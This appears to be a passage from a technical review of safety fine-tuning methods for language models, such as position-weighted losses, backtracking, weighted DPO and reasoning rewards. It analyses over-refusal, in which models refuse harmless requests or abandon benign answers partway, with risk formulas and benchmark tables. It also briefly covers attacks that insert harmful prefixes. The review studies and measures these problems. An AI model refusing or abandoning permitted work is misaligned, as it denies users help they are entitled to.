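A small training step on harmful examples changes m by about η · (a − b), where η is the learning rate, a measures how closely the harmful examples' gradient aligns with the gradient for refusing x, and b measures how closely it aligns with the gradient for answering x helpfully. Chen and colleagues found that a was larger than b on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each step on harmful data therefore tends to push the model towards refusing look-alikes, and the correct examples have to offset this.

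This suggests how token weights could add to over-refusal. Words such as "cannot" appear in refusals of all kinds, so they probably account for much of the alignment with refusing. Doubling their weight would double their contribution to the push toward refusing. Chen and colleagues didn't test token weights, so this is an extrapolation from their analysis.

They considered reducing the weight of the harmful examples, but worried that the model would then refuse too few harmful requests. Their method, GOAL, instead removes the part of the look-alike examples' gradient that lies along the main refusal directions, and adds a loss that separates harmful and look-alike requests inside the model. They report a relative improvement in over-refusal of up to 14% over the next-best method, and slightly better safety. Like matched data, GOAL needs look-alike examples with good answers.

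### Refusals over the course of training

Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B's over-refusal fell over successive epochs of W-DOOR training. The model may have first learned to refuse broadly and then learned which requests to refuse. But if the measured rate also includes XSTest's unsafe prompts, the drop could mean that the model was answering more of them.

With uniform weights, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found that refusals of toxic prompts and of safe look-alikes rose together during training. They attribute this to the two kinds of prompt producing highly similar gradients throughout, so that what the model learned about one carried over to the other.

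In their measurements on a plainly harmless prompt, a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, when it should have been close to zero. Over-refusal of ordinary requests may therefore peak before training ends, even while refusals of look-alikes keep rising. A developer who stopped training early to limit refusals of look-alikes could end up with a model that is more likely to refuse other requests.

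## Benign answers abandoned partway

A model that has learned to break off a harmful answer may also break off a harmless one. For example, it might give someone two of the five steps for disposing of old medicines, then apologise and say that it can't help.

Other events can look much the same to the user:

| Event | What the user receives | What ended or changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-response refusal | Part of the answer, then a refusal | The model's own choice of tokens |
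| Refusal at the start | No answer | The model's own choice of tokens |
| Late caveat | The whole answer, plus a warning | The model's own choice of tokens |
| Length cut-off | Part of the answer, often ending mid-sentence | A limit on the number of tokens |
| Filter stop | Part of the answer, perhaps with a notice | A separate system that checks the text |

The late caveat is the easiest to mistake for an abandoned answer because both can use the same words. "I can't recommend a dose" is a caveat if it follows a full explanation of how a painkiller works, but a refusal if it cuts that explanation short. An evaluator has to check whether the answer is complete.

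Most of the usual tests don't check whether a model abandons a harmless answer partway. Multiple-choice benchmarks involve no written answer to abandon. Other tests search for stock refusal phrases near the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, score their attacks by looking for such phrases in the 50 tokens after a harmful passage. That may be enough to see whether a model recovers from the passage, but it would cover only the first twelfth of a harmless 600-token answer. Searching the whole response finds late refusals but also flags a good letter of complaint that contains "I cannot accept". A judge model that reads the whole response can distinguish the two, but only if it is instructed to identify where the refusal began.

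### How small risks add up

Suppose that at every token of a harmless answer the model has a small probability p of starting a refusal. It reaches the end of an L-token answer only if it avoids this L times in a row, so the chance that it abandons the answer is

1 − (1 − p)^L

| Risk per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
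| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% | 95.0% |

If the model has a p = 0.0001 chance of abandoning a benign answer at each token, it abandons about 2% of 200-token answers and 9.5% of 1,000-token answers. A test with 250 safe prompts that checked only the first 50 tokens of each answer would find about one refusal, which would not raise concern. Limiting the abandonment rate to 1% for 1,000-token answers requires a per-token risk of about one in 100,000.

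The formula assumes that the risk of a refusal is the same at every token and for every request, and that refusals at different tokens are independent. Probably none of these assumptions holds exactly. If the risk varies by position, the chance of a refusal somewhere in the answer becomes 1 − Π_t (1 − p_t), where p_t is the risk at position t given no earlier refusal. The risk probably jumps at risky-looking words and at the start of a new paragraph, where it is easier to change direction.

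The risk of abandoning a benign answer may also fall as the answer goes on. Lyu and colleagues found that base models' next-token predictions become more certain after the opening, which leaves less probability for a change of direction. They measured this on refusals and harmful answers, so the pattern could differ on harmless ones. The training data also matters. The safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues contain at most 100 tokens of harmful text, so any side effect on harmless answers might be strongest in the first 100 tokens. DeRTa rewards an apology at every position of a harmful answer, so there is less reason to expect its side effects, if any, to fade as the answer goes on.

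The model abandons fewer answers overall when the risk varies between requests, even if the average risk is the same. Suppose 90% of requests carry no risk and the other 10% carry a risk of 0.001 per token. The average is still 0.0001, but the model abandons 6.3% of 1,000-token answers, compared with 9.5% when every request carries the average risk. All the failures fall on the risky 10% of requests, and the people making those requests would lose 63% of their answers.

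How often a refusal interrupts a benign answer also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, a refusal with a probability of 0.0001 at each token never appears. Under random sampling, it appears about once in 10,000 tokens, unless the settings exclude unlikely tokens. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinarily tuned Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of harmful requests under greedy decoding and 14.4% under sampling. A greedy test of harmless answers could similarly miss refusals that users would see under sampling.

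### Benign refusals in models trained to refuse late

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They tested models trained to refuse mid-response in the way Qi and colleagues proposed, and compared them with the untouched chat models on seven ordinary benchmarks and XSTest. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B-IT:

| Test | Untouched model | Trained to refuse mid-response |
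|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, MATH, BBH and HumanEval | 0.0% on each | 0.0% on each |
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SimpleQA | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| XSTest | 14.0% | 12.8% |

There is no sign of a cost in these figures. The increase on GPQA Diamond amounts to one refusal in 198 questions, and the XSTest rate went down. The training did increase refusals partway through harmful answers. After 500 tokens, the trained model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the untouched model.

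In the paper's text, however, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that this training substantially increases over-refusal, often to double-digit rates. In the Gemma results, the only double-digit rate is on XSTest, where the untouched model refused even more. The claim may rest on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the other model they tested with this training, since they separately mention higher over-refusal there. For now, the training seems to change over-refusal in different directions in the two models, so it would be wrong to quote the claim as if it held for both.

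They also plotted benign refusals against depth, up to 600 tokens into the answer, and describe the trained models' false positives as higher and less stable at greater depth. How worrying this is depends on how they calculated the rate. If it includes every refusal up to that depth, it has to rise even when the risk per token is constant, as in the table of cumulative risks. A rise in a rate that includes only refusals in the next few dozen tokens would mean that the risk per token grows with depth, and long answers would be abandoned more often than the simple formula predicts.

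The zero on GSM8K gives a rough upper limit on the risk for maths. If it means no refusals in all 1,319 test questions, the true rate is probably below 0.23% per answer. If solutions are about 150 tokens long, which I think is a reasonable assumption for this test, the risk per token would then be below 0.000015. At that limit, the model would still abandon about 1.5% of 1,000-token answers. The result is weak evidence about long, legitimate answers on drug interactions or network security, because nothing in a grade-school maths problem resembles a harmful answer. The limit also holds only if the refusal check covered the whole solution.

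### Checking the text at inference instead

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose a method that doesn't train the model. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, it makes a temporary copy of the response and adds the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. In one version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens from there, and if they contain a refusal, the system returns that refusal and stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues unchanged. In the other version, a linear classifier uses the model's internal state at the markers to determine whether to stop the answer.

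False alarms are easier to count with checks that run during generation than in a trained model, because each check returns a yes or no at a known position. The chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of checks. A 1,000-token answer checked every 100 tokens faces ten checks, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per check would stop about 2% of benign answers of that length.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B-IT | MMLU | HumanEval | BBH | XSTest |
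|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the markers | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Linear classifier | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B, an outside filter | 13.2% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The XSTest figures of 6.2% and 0.4% for the checks presumably count only false alarms and leave out the refusals that Gemma writes by itself, so a user would encounter both. Although these figures are lower than the untouched model's 14.0%, the checks can't have made Gemma more willing to answer, because a check can only stop an answer. The figures for mid-response training describe the model's own refusals, so subtracting one row from the other would be misleading.

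With that caution, the classifier is a useful comparison. It caught 99.7% to 100% of harmful answers at 500 tokens, far more than the model trained to refuse, and its false alarms stayed under 2% on all eight tests. An operator who controls the system that runs the model can use a classifier for late refusals instead of training them in through the loss function. This won't protect a model whose weights are released, because users can switch the classifier off.

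### Can the model tell harmless text from harmful text?

A model should rarely refuse partway through a harmless answer if it can distinguish harmful from harmless text at every position. Researchers test whether it can by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. If a probe can separate harmful from harmless examples, the hidden states contain information the model could use to tell them apart.

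*Any-Depth Alignment* and an earlier paper both looked at how easily a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless answers can be told apart as a response goes on. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took hidden states every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of each answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of answer became harder to distinguish from the states at the most recent token, but easier to distinguish from the states at the inserted markers. Across several model families, probes on those markers were more than 99.5% accurate.

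The earlier paper, *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), trained a separate probe for each layer and token position. It found that disguising a harmful request made it much harder to separate from harmless ones at the first response token. The paper's defence improved the separation after a certain position. This shows that a model can begin a response while distinguishing poorly between harmful and harmless requests, but the finding concerns disguised requests, not response length. The evidence that ordinary states become harder to separate as a response lengthens comes from *Any-Depth Alignment*.

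That blurring matters for position-weighted training because a model that refuses mid-response has to decide from its state at the latest token, with no marker to help. If harmless and harmful answers produce similar states at that point, training the model to refuse after harmful answers will tend to make it refuse after harmless ones too. This inference is fairly loose, because the entanglement appears in a two-dimensional picture of states that have thousands of dimensions, and safety training can itself change the states. The harmful answers also came from a single jailbroken GPT model while the harmless ones came from two public datasets, so a probe may have partly learned to recognise who wrote the text. However, the same probe caught nearly all the harmful answers that attacks drew from the tested models themselves, which suggests that it didn't rely on style alone.

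### Training against consistency

Lyu and colleagues regard autoregressive consistency as essential for harmless answers because it keeps a text consistent in topic and style, but they propose a training method to break it after harmful text. The method takes a written refusal, cuts it at 32 random positions and inserts the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut. It then picks the position where the model most strongly favors continuing the harmful answer, and trains the model to produce the refusal from there.

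On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of inserted harmful passages from 77–86% with ordinary safety tuning to 3–6%. The effect on helpfulness is unknown, because Lyu and colleagues report no benchmark, over-refusal test or results on harmless answers for any of their models. They used harmless data only in the training loss, as Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own answers. Their safety score doesn't measure helpfulness either, since a model that apologised every 50 tokens regardless of content would score perfectly.

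That measurement would be useful for two reasons. First, the method weakens, in one setting, a tendency that harmless answers depend on. Second, its batches contain equal amounts of safety and harmless data, whereas Qi and colleagues used four times as much harmless data as safety data. In preliminary experiments with a different method, Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that an equal mix made their models substantially less helpful without making them meaningfully safer, and they settled on 90% harmless data. Their harmless examples came from another dataset rather than from the model itself, so the equal mix may have reduced helpfulness more than it would in the training of Lyu and colleagues.

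### What resets reveal about false alarms

Backtracking, a method from Zhang, Chi and colleagues, teaches a model to produce a special reset token when its answer turns unsafe. The system then removes the text before the token from the answer, and the model starts again with that text still in its context. The training data resembles safety recovery examples, with the reset token placed before the refusal. One difference is that a safety classifier chooses where to cut the answer, so the unfinished answer is already unsafe when the model learns to stop.

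Backtracking also includes training against needless stops. Its preference stage uses two kinds of response pair. One favours resetting after an unsafe opening. The other favours a complete safe response over a version that stops partway, resets and then gives an unsafe one. This second kind may not teach the model to avoid needless resets, because the model can learn to avoid the rejected version for its unsafe ending alone. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention a cleaner pair, in which the text after the needless reset is also safe, but they didn't try it.

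| Result | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, ordinary tuning | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, backtracking | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Responses to those requests that contained a reset | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, ordinary tuning | 5.20 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, backtracking | 4.96 | 7.12 |

The backtracking Llama reset half of its responses, although the ordinarily tuned Llama gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty of the same requests. Zhang, Chi and colleagues accept that some resets followed text that was still safe. In one of their examples, the model resets after the word "Sure". That fits the conjecture that models learn to treat a harmless prefix as a cue to refuse, but the request was violent, so the user lost no legitimate help. Some of the other resets may also have been needed, since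 a model that can reset might begin unsafe answers more often.

The models reportedly "virtually never backtrack" on harmless tasks. MT-Bench, the helpfulness test, calls for 160 responses, and even zero resets in 160 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. Scores fell by 0.24 on Gemma and rose by 0.44 on Llama, which looks more like noise than a loss of helpfulness. The comparison with ordinarily tuned models is at least fair, because they were trained on the same data.

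A false alarm also does less damage here than in a model that only refuses. If the model resets and then answers properly, the user loses only time. On the harmful requests, where resets were frequent, the first useful token came about a second later on average, and the system's useful output per second fell by 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this delay at a similar level of safety. An operator can't adjust a model trained with ordinary recovery examples this way, because its refusals consist of common words that it also uses for other purposes.

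Later methods aim to discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset is wasteful when only a phrase in several pages is at fault, and it lets the model return to any point and replace the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by using one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back. With either method, a false alarm on page three of a harmless report might delete a sentence instead of the whole report.

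### Training the model to carry on

Benign anchor data already teaches a model to continue harmless answers, but only up to the length of the training answers. Most of Alpaca's original answers are a few sentences long, so a model anchored on them would get little practice at continuing past the first hundred tokens or so. A developer worried about late refusals should include anchor answers that are as long as the ones users will ask for and that cover topics close to harmful topics.

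A more active approach starts the model off with a mistake and trains it to recover. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen et al., 2025) does this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For half of the prompts in the safety and over-refusal sets, the reasoning begins with up to 500 words from another model. This supplied text leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it changes course, and the training signal covers only the tokens after the supplied text.

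The baseline is DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on the same prompts without supplied reasoning. The middle columns give helpfulness scores on XSTest, where higher is better. The last column gives the share of responses to harmful requests that were safe when the evaluators supplied unsafe reasoning.

| Model | Original, XSTest | DAPO, XSTest | With recovery training, XSTest | Safe responses, DAPO → recovery training |
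|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 79.2% → 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 80.5% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 72.1 | 91.0 | 80.2% → 99.7% |

Ordinary training lowered the Llama model's helpfulness by 12 points, while recovery training didn't lower it at all. On Qwen-14B, recovery training brought no gain on XSTest because ordinary training hadn't lowered the model's score. On a second over-refusal test, the model scored 2.6 points higher with recovery training than with DAPO.

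The ablations suggest that the harmless half of the data matters. When Peng and colleagues supplied flawed reasoning for harmful requests only, helpfulness fell as the share of such prompts rose. This resembles the risk with safety recovery examples, which also train recovery in only one direction. The evidence is indirect because the ablations didn't test whether restoring the harmless half under the same conditions would bring helpfulness back. Lengthening the flawed reasoning from 100 to 500 words didn't reduce helpfulness, but at 700 words both helpfulness and safety declined.

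These models learn to abandon a needless refusal while still thinking. A score for the final response can't show whether this also stops them from abandoning a good answer halfway through. Equivalent training examples would be simple to build for a model without written reasoning. Each would contain a safe request and the first words of a refusal, with a full answer as the target. It would be sensible to check that such examples don't make justified refusals easier to reverse, although safety scores rose when Peng and colleagues used theirs.

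### A test that would measure it

None of these papers compares position-weighted with uniformly weighted training on how often models abandon harmless answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest, but its baseline is the model before further tuning, so any difference would include the effect of the tuning itself. The right comparison needs two models whose training differs only in the weights, one with equal weight on every position where a refusal can start and the other with the position weights under test. A third model, trained only on refusals at the start of a response, would show whether teaching late refusal makes models abandon more harmless answers.

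All three would then write answers of 1,000 tokens or more to safe requests, some plainly harmless and some on sensitive subjects such as medicine, chemistry and crime fiction. The sampling settings should match what users get. A judge would read each full answer and mark the token where any refusal began, counting caveats and length cut-offs separately.

Because answers end at different lengths, the fair measure of risk at each depth is the number of refusals that begin there divided by the number of answers still running. If 900 answers reach token 500 and nine turn into refusals over the next 100 tokens, the risk in that stretch is 1%, or about 0.0001 per token. Plotting the risk by token position would show whether it is constant and whether it drops beyond the longest harmful prefix in the training data. Distinguishing an abandonment rate of 2% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence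 would require about 2,300 answers from each model.

Another version of the test takes less compute because it needs no sampling. The evaluator supplies a complete, good answer and records the probability the model assigns to a refusal at every position. A few hundred answers are then enough to detect risks as small as 0.0001. Refusals often begin with "I", but so do many ordinary sentences, so the evaluator would have to compute the probability of a longer phrase, such as "I cannot help with", at each position. This method would still miss refusals in unexpected words.

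## Preference training, reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Most of the methods described so far train on written responses, where a position weight multiplies each token's term in the loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead use a judgement of the whole response, and a position weight changes how much that judgement affects the training of each token.

### Constrained fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

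Constrained fine-tuning looks like ordinary training on examples, but Qi and colleagues derive its loss from a reward with a KL penalty. In the derivation, writing a token is an action, and the reward comes only when the response ends. The value V(z) of a token z is the reward the model can expect if it writes z and then carries on. At each position t, the objective is to raise the expected value, minus β_t times the KL divergence from the original aligned model p₀. The model that does this best is

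p*(z) = p₀(z) · e^(V(z)/β_t) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the aligned model finds two tokens equally likely, and one is worth 1 more than the other. With β = 2, the better token's probability rises only from 50% to 62%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 88%, and with β = 0.1 the better token becomes about 22,000 times likelier than the other. β_t is therefore the price of moving away from the aligned model at position t.

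A customer's training data contains no rewards, so the derivation needs an assumption: each token in a training example is better than what the aligned model would have written on average. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, turns a difference in value into a probability of being preferred:

σ(V(y_t) − average V of a token drawn from p₀)

Solving the first equation for V and substituting it here makes Z cancel and leaves

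σ(β_t · d_t + β_t · KL(p₀ ‖ p*))

where d_t is the rise in the training token's log probability, now measured for the model in training. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping that term gives a lower bound, σ(β_t · d_t). (Qi and colleagues write the two models in the opposite order inside the KL term, but the step only needs the term to be non-negative.) Taking minus the logarithm, dividing by β_t to keep gradients comparable across positions and summing gives the constrained loss, apart from a constant factor of 2.

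The derivation works for any set of β values, so the reason for giving the first five tokens large ones comes from the finding that alignment is shallow. The objective contains no reward for safety and promotes it only by keeping the model close to p₀. A large β therefore makes the model give up task reward in the opening tokens whether or not the request is harmful, which fits the losses that constrained fine-tuning caused on harmless maths data.

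### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is −log σ(β · m), with

m = log[p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)]

Here p_ref is a reference model, usually the model before this training. The whole pair shares one sigmoid, so every token gets the same weight, whereas constrained fine-tuning has a sigmoid for each token.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, apply the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They first fine-tune a model on 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples with written reasoning. The model then writes five responses to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the two together. Responses whose overall scores differ by more than 0.5 can form a training pair. The loss is

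L = w_reasoning · L_reasoning + w_answer · L_answer

Each L is an ordinary DPO loss computed on one part alone. The weights come from the difference in harmfulness between the preferred and rejected responses:

w_reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

and likewise for the answer. If the preferred response scores 0.1 on both parts and the rejected one scores 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, the differences are −0.1 and −0.8. The answer gets 89% of the weight and the reasoning 11%. Reasoning always comes first, so this is a coarse position weight that changes from pair to pair.

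The reasoning weight can become negative when the preferred response has the more harmful reasoning. If that difference were +0.1 instead of −0.1, the weight would be −0.14. A negative weight steers training towards the safer reasoning, which is desirable, but it also leaves the loss without a lower limit. Hu and colleagues multiply both weights by 0.2 to help stabilise training, though they don't mention negative weights as a reason.

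The scores used to set the weights are also noisy. When the judge's instructions were reworded, its new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

The best test of the weights is a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B in which both methods used the same preference data:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.42% | 58.93 |
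| Ordinary DPO | 1.83% | 57.66 |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 0.81% | 58.27 |

The weighted version scored better on both measures, but the MMLU difference is only about one standard error, assuming the full test set and independent errors. About four-fifths of the safety gain comes from requests written in code or cipher, and the two methods tied at 1.82% on plain harmful requests. A large gain would have been surprising, since the weights were motivated by failures in which the reasoning and the answer disagree about safety, and these made up only about 15% of the total.

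Splitting the response also changes the loss regardless of the weights, because each part now has its own sigmoid. A run with two losses and fixed equal weights would show how much the weights contribute.

Elsewhere in the results, ordinary DPO appears to do far more harm. Mistral-7B's MMLU score falls from 48.3 to 41.5, which Hu and colleagues cite as an example of lost utility. But the DPO baseline used different preference data, and its MMLU average and standard deviation both match the Llama-2-7B row to two decimals. The figure is probably a copying error, and it shouldn't count as evidence that uniform weighting damages a model.

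The learning rate had a much larger effect than the weights. These are results for Alignment-Weighted DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, which had an attack success rate of 7.6% and an MMLU score of 51.6 beforehand:

| Learning rate | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.57% | 51.4 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.70% | 51.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.85% | 50.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.58% | 48.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.93% | 26.1 |

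A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which was used for the other models, produced most of the safety gain and lowered the MMLU score by about one point. The main results for this model are from twice that rate, which removed most of the remaining attack success and lowered the score by another two points. At the highest rate, the score was close to the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

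Hu and colleagues report no over-refusal test, though their preference data gives some reason to run one. They used only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that also contains harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, to discourage exaggerated caution. A model that learned to refuse anything suspicious could therefore do well in this training, on the attack tests and on MMLU.

### Deeper suppression without position weights

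Training can also change a model at later positions without position weights. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, keep the ordinary DPO loss but change the order of the training pairs. The model answers each prompt before training, and a pair counts as easy if the answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, with about half the pairs available a quarter of the way through. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model.

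Replacing the reference model between stages matters for any loss of helpfulness. DPO discourages a model from moving far from its reference, and each replacement resets that distance to zero. After three stages, the model can be much further from where it began than it likely would be with a fixed reference.

Kumar and colleagues compared the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses before and after training. Over positions 20 to 100, it fell by 3.3 on average with ordinary DPO and by 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical token in that range therefore became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum.

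They trained three models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. The scores below are averages over three training runs, with ordinary DPO first and the curriculum second. The harmful response rate is the average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful responses | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2% → 13.9% | 59.9 → 57.9 | 59.7 → 56.5 | 0.1% → 0.3% |
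| Qwen3-8B | 38.1% → 13.3% | 71.0 → 70.1 | 79.1 → 80.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3% → 2.6% | 62.9 → 59.9 | 70.1 → 70.3 | 1.6% → 1.1% |

The MMLU losses are small but unlikely to be due to chance, since each is at least five times the standard deviation between training runs. Few of the earlier methods can be checked this way because their inventors trained only once. Kumar and colleagues describe the loss as one to three points on a single benchmark, which leaves out Llama's 3.2-point fall on HellaSwag. That fall is less certain because HellaSwag scores varied by more than a point between runs. There are no benchmark scores for the models before safety training, so any loss that ordinary DPO and the curriculum share cannot be measured.

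Kumar and colleagues trained Yi with four passes through the data per stage because five slightly reduced the quality of its responses, another hint that the training can make a model less helpful.

The curriculum strengthened suppression at every depth, so the lost MMLU points may not be due to depth. Summed over the first 128 positions, suppression was about three times that of ordinary DPO, and over positions 20 to 100 it was 2.7 times. Suppression in the opening must therefore have increased at least as much, proportionally, as in the later text. The result fits Young's prediction that more total divergence may reduce knowledge somewhat, but it doesn't show that divergence late in a response does more harm than the same amount at the start.

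Separating the effect of position from that of total suppression would take two models with equal total suppression, one with most of it at the opening and the other with it spread out. Comparing costs at equal safety would also help, and Kumar and colleagues came close. With three-quarters of the data, their curriculum matched or beat ordinary DPO on every safety benchmark for Llama and Qwen. But the breakdown for these runs covers only safety and how often the model favoured the safe response, not MMLU.

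The over-refusal rates are too close to zero to reveal much about how the methods differ. On 250 safe prompts, a rate of 0.1% amounts to one refusal across three runs. The training data may explain the low rates. The preferred responses had to be safe but didn't all have to be refusals, and an automatic labeller judged about a tenth of the training prompts not clearly harmful. The methods could still differ on harder prompts than XSTest's.

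### Rewards for safe reasoning

Safety training can harm reasoning models more, because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such models with four rewards for harmful prompts: the reasoning should assess whether the request is safe, neither the reasoning nor the answer should contain harmful content, the two should agree, and the answer should offer constructive advice. Another language model awards up to one point for each.

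The method adds the four scores together and trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation, so four responses that earn 4, 3, 3 and 2 points get about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in a response gets that response's number, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer, so the separate rewards don't act as position weights.

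To protect reasoning ability, the training mixes in maths, coding and general problems and compares two gradients. When the safety gradient g_s points against the reasoning gradient g_r, the method replaces it with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that would undo reasoning. For example, if g_s = (1, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), the new safety gradient is (1, 0). Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected update causes no loss of reasoning to first order, meaning for small enough steps. Curvature can still cause some loss, but their bound limits it.

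The method also weakens the protection by filtering the reasoning problems. Before computing g_r, it keeps only those that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the correction removes less of the safety update. The calculation is therefore most likely to omit the problems on which safety training would harm performance most.

Each score below is an average over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge. STAR-1 is an existing method that fine-tunes on complete written examples of safe reasoning and answers. The GRPO column shows results from training with a single reward for whether the response is safe.

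| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Original | STAR-1 | GRPO, one safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² kept the average within 1.5 points of the original, while STAR-1 lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points. The averages are noisy because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points. A loss on one task may also not show in them. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, or about ten problems, though this drop could also be due to chance. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

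It isn't clear how much the gradient correction contributed. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a 500-problem maths test and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. Both differences are smaller than two standard errors. Training on reasoning problems may by itself account for much of the preserved ability.

Sun and colleagues also compared the trained models with the originals token by token. On safety data, the KL divergence stayed high throughout the response, and on general data it stayed low. This is the pattern one would hope for, with a deep change on harmful requests and little change elsewhere. Over-refusal tests on the 7B model give a less comfortable result:

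| 7B model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average false refusals | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without benign rewards | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with benign rewards | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Without benign rewards, the model refused almost half of the safe prompts, ten times as many as the original model. The benign rewards train it to recognize in its reasoning that a harmless request is harmless and then answer it well, which is somewhat like training models to recover from needless refusals. Adding these rewards more than halved the false refusals but lowered safety by three points. The model still refused 39% of the FalseReject prompts, even though the benign training data came from the same collection.

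The paper's best results for the 7B model seem to come from the version without benign rewards, which refuses most. The paper's main safety scores match that version's to two decimals, and an ablation table pairs the same safety scores with the published maths and coding scores. The 64.8 reasoning average and the 22.3% false-refusal rate therefore probably come from different versions of the model.

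KL divergence on general data can be low despite so many false refusals if that data contains few requests that look harmful. Repeating the measurement on safe prompts with risky wording, for both versions of the model, would be more informative. The improvement from benign rewards suggests that over-refusal depended heavily on what the model was trained on, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the less cautious version was also less deeply aligned.

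These three papers test single responses. An agent working through a long task could face a safety penalty that varies from step to step. None of the papers measures how such a penalty affects task completion, and their benchmark scores can't substitute for that measurement.
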